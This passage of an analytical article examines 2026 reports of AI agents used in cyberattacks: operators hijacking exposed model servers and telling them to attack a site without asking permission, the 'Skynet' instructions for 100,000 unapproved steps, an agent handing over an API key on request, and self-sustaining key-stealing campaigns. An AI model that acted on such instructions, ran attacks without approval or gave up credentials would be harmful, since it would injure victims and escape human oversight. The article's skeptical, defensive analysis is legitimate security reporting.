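The decoy did not run any of the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the October report, so the case shows what the operators wanted rather than what the agent could do. A prompt can set a limit of 100,000 steps whether or not an agent can work for that long, and the Vending-Bench agents lost track of their businesses within a few thousand messages. Most of the more than 127,000 outside requests that the decoy logged came from people or programs looking for open models and had nothing to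 do with Skynet. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* acknowledges that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers there were or how many victims Skynet had, but it also says that the agent stole credentials.

Another firm, Zenity Labs, detected three operators between March and May who had taken over exposed model servers, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). One of them loaded an attack framework and told the hijacked model to attack a working French auction site and not to ask for permission. This is evidence of an attempted attack, but not of a successful break-in.

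The table separates what investigators saw in the main cases from what they concluded and from what attackers had only planned.

| Case | Seen | Inferred | Only planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit reported in May | The exploit | AI helped to find the flaw and write the code | Use against many victims |
| Six-hour theft | Thousands of stolen credentials and the agents' instructions | The attacker wanted money | – |
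| PaperCut | Attacks on hundreds of organisations | AI helped with the exploits and the target list | – |
| exploit_agent | The system, stolen data and scripts on one server | The agent's exploits got into organisations | – |
| ARTEX | Intrusions in several countries | Which groups were responsible | – |
| Skynet | Instructions sent to a decoy | Operators used it elsewhere | 100,000 steps without approval |

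### The jobs people kept

In most of these cases a person chose the victims, or at least the kind of victim. exploit_agent's operator favoured three French sectors, and ARTEX does nothing without an objective. People also picked the targets in the attacks that Anthropic reported in September. The Skynet instructions would have left the agent to find victims itself, but nobody saw an agent use them. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, but no criminal was running them.

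Attackers also had to get hold of models. Google calls the cost of good models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's article on the September report. Many steal access instead of paying for it. Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026, some of which ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. The worst reached $1 million. Biometric Update reports that somebody got one of METR's keys by asking an exposed agent for it, then used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000, enough to pay for more than 3,500 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardest network.

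This gives criminals a large advantage over an honest business. On many days, Mona's tokens cost as much as the café took in, while a thief's tokens cost him nothing until the owner notices. Help Net Security reports that Google found underground shops selling stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Google also reported that the average advertised price of an account more than doubled during 2026, so demand seems to be strong.

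One part of this work, stealing keys to AI models, may be becoming autonomous. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, the agents used stolen keys to run models that searched for more keys, and Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", as The Vanguard USA reports. None of the legitimate AI-run businesses has covered its own computing costs. But Amazon's description does not rule out that people started the campaign, maintained it and took the profits.

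People also had to set up the servers, and several left them open to anyone. exploit_agent's server was one. Another, which Google described in September, held a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels, though some of those may belong to legitimate testers. The public evidence therefore comes disproportionately from careless attackers, and may understate what careful ones can do.

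Turning access into money is the least automated part of these attacks. A criminal with 8.2 million stolen records has to find a buyer, and one who wants a ransom has to negotiate and collect it. Using a victim's computers to earn cryptocurrency requires neither a buyer nor a negotiation, which may be why the Skynet instructions relied on it. Nobody seems to have published what any of these operations earned after costs, so they can't be judged as businesses the way a vending machine can.

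### A threshold, or old methods at higher speed

The title of Google's November report includes the phrase "significant threshold". John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, gave a less dramatic account in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He said that, for the most part, attackers are not using groundbreaking methods and are still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

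Hultquist's description better fits the evidence on how attackers get in. exploit_agent used flaws with published fixes, and the FBI found ARTEX especially good at getting into neglected systems such as supplier portals. Symantec also saw nothing new in the individual techniques. But the threshold is real when it comes to how much work a person has to do. An attacker who no longer has to study each fix and write each exploit can watch many products at once, around the clock.

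Google's figures on software flaws are limited evidence about attacks run by AI agents. Published flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Attackers' use of AI may explain part of this, but defenders also use AI to find flaws, and August's unusual count does not establish a trend. The zero-day counts also have little to do with exploit_agent, which worked on flaws that already had fixes.

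Many AI-written exploits don't work. After fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that failed when people tested them. Defenders had to check each one. An automated attacker loses little when an exploit fails, but the number of exploits written is a poor guide to the number of successful break-ins, and we would need exploit_agent's success rate to judge whether it is effective.

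Google also says that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces, so defenders can spot them more easily. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how long the attacker needs to stay. Suppose that a quiet intruder spends ten days in a network with a 1% chance per hour of being caught, and a noisy one spends three hours with a 30% chance per hour:

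quiet intruder: 0.99^240 ≈ 9% chance of staying unnoticed

noisy intruder: 0.70^3 ≈ 34% chance of staying unnoticed

Under these invented figures, which assume that someone is watching day and night, the noisy intruder would do better until its chance of being caught rose to about 55% per hour. A thief who wants a database can accept the noise more easily than a spy who needs to go unnoticed while reading a ministry's email for a year. TechRadar reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these tools selectively for that reason.

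Almost everyone who reported these cases sells protection against them. Google's blog post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* gives two short paragraphs of warning and then introduces Google AI Threat Defense, a product that combines several of the company's services. Symantec and CrowdStrike also sell security products, and Amazon sells cloud services. The FBI has nothing to sell, but its alert took the three-hour figure from Microsoft's data and, according to The Vanguard USA, the count of exposed control panels from the security company Censys.

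This gives more reason to distrust the slogans than the findings. Google could have announced autonomous attacks in September, when it knew of the six-hour theft, but it said it hadn't seen one. Its November report also includes details that make the threat look more manageable, such as the noise and the reliance on old flaws. The PaperCut attacker waited four days after the flaws became public. If the fix was available by then, as it usually is, customers who installed it within three days were safe from that campaign without buying an AI defense product.
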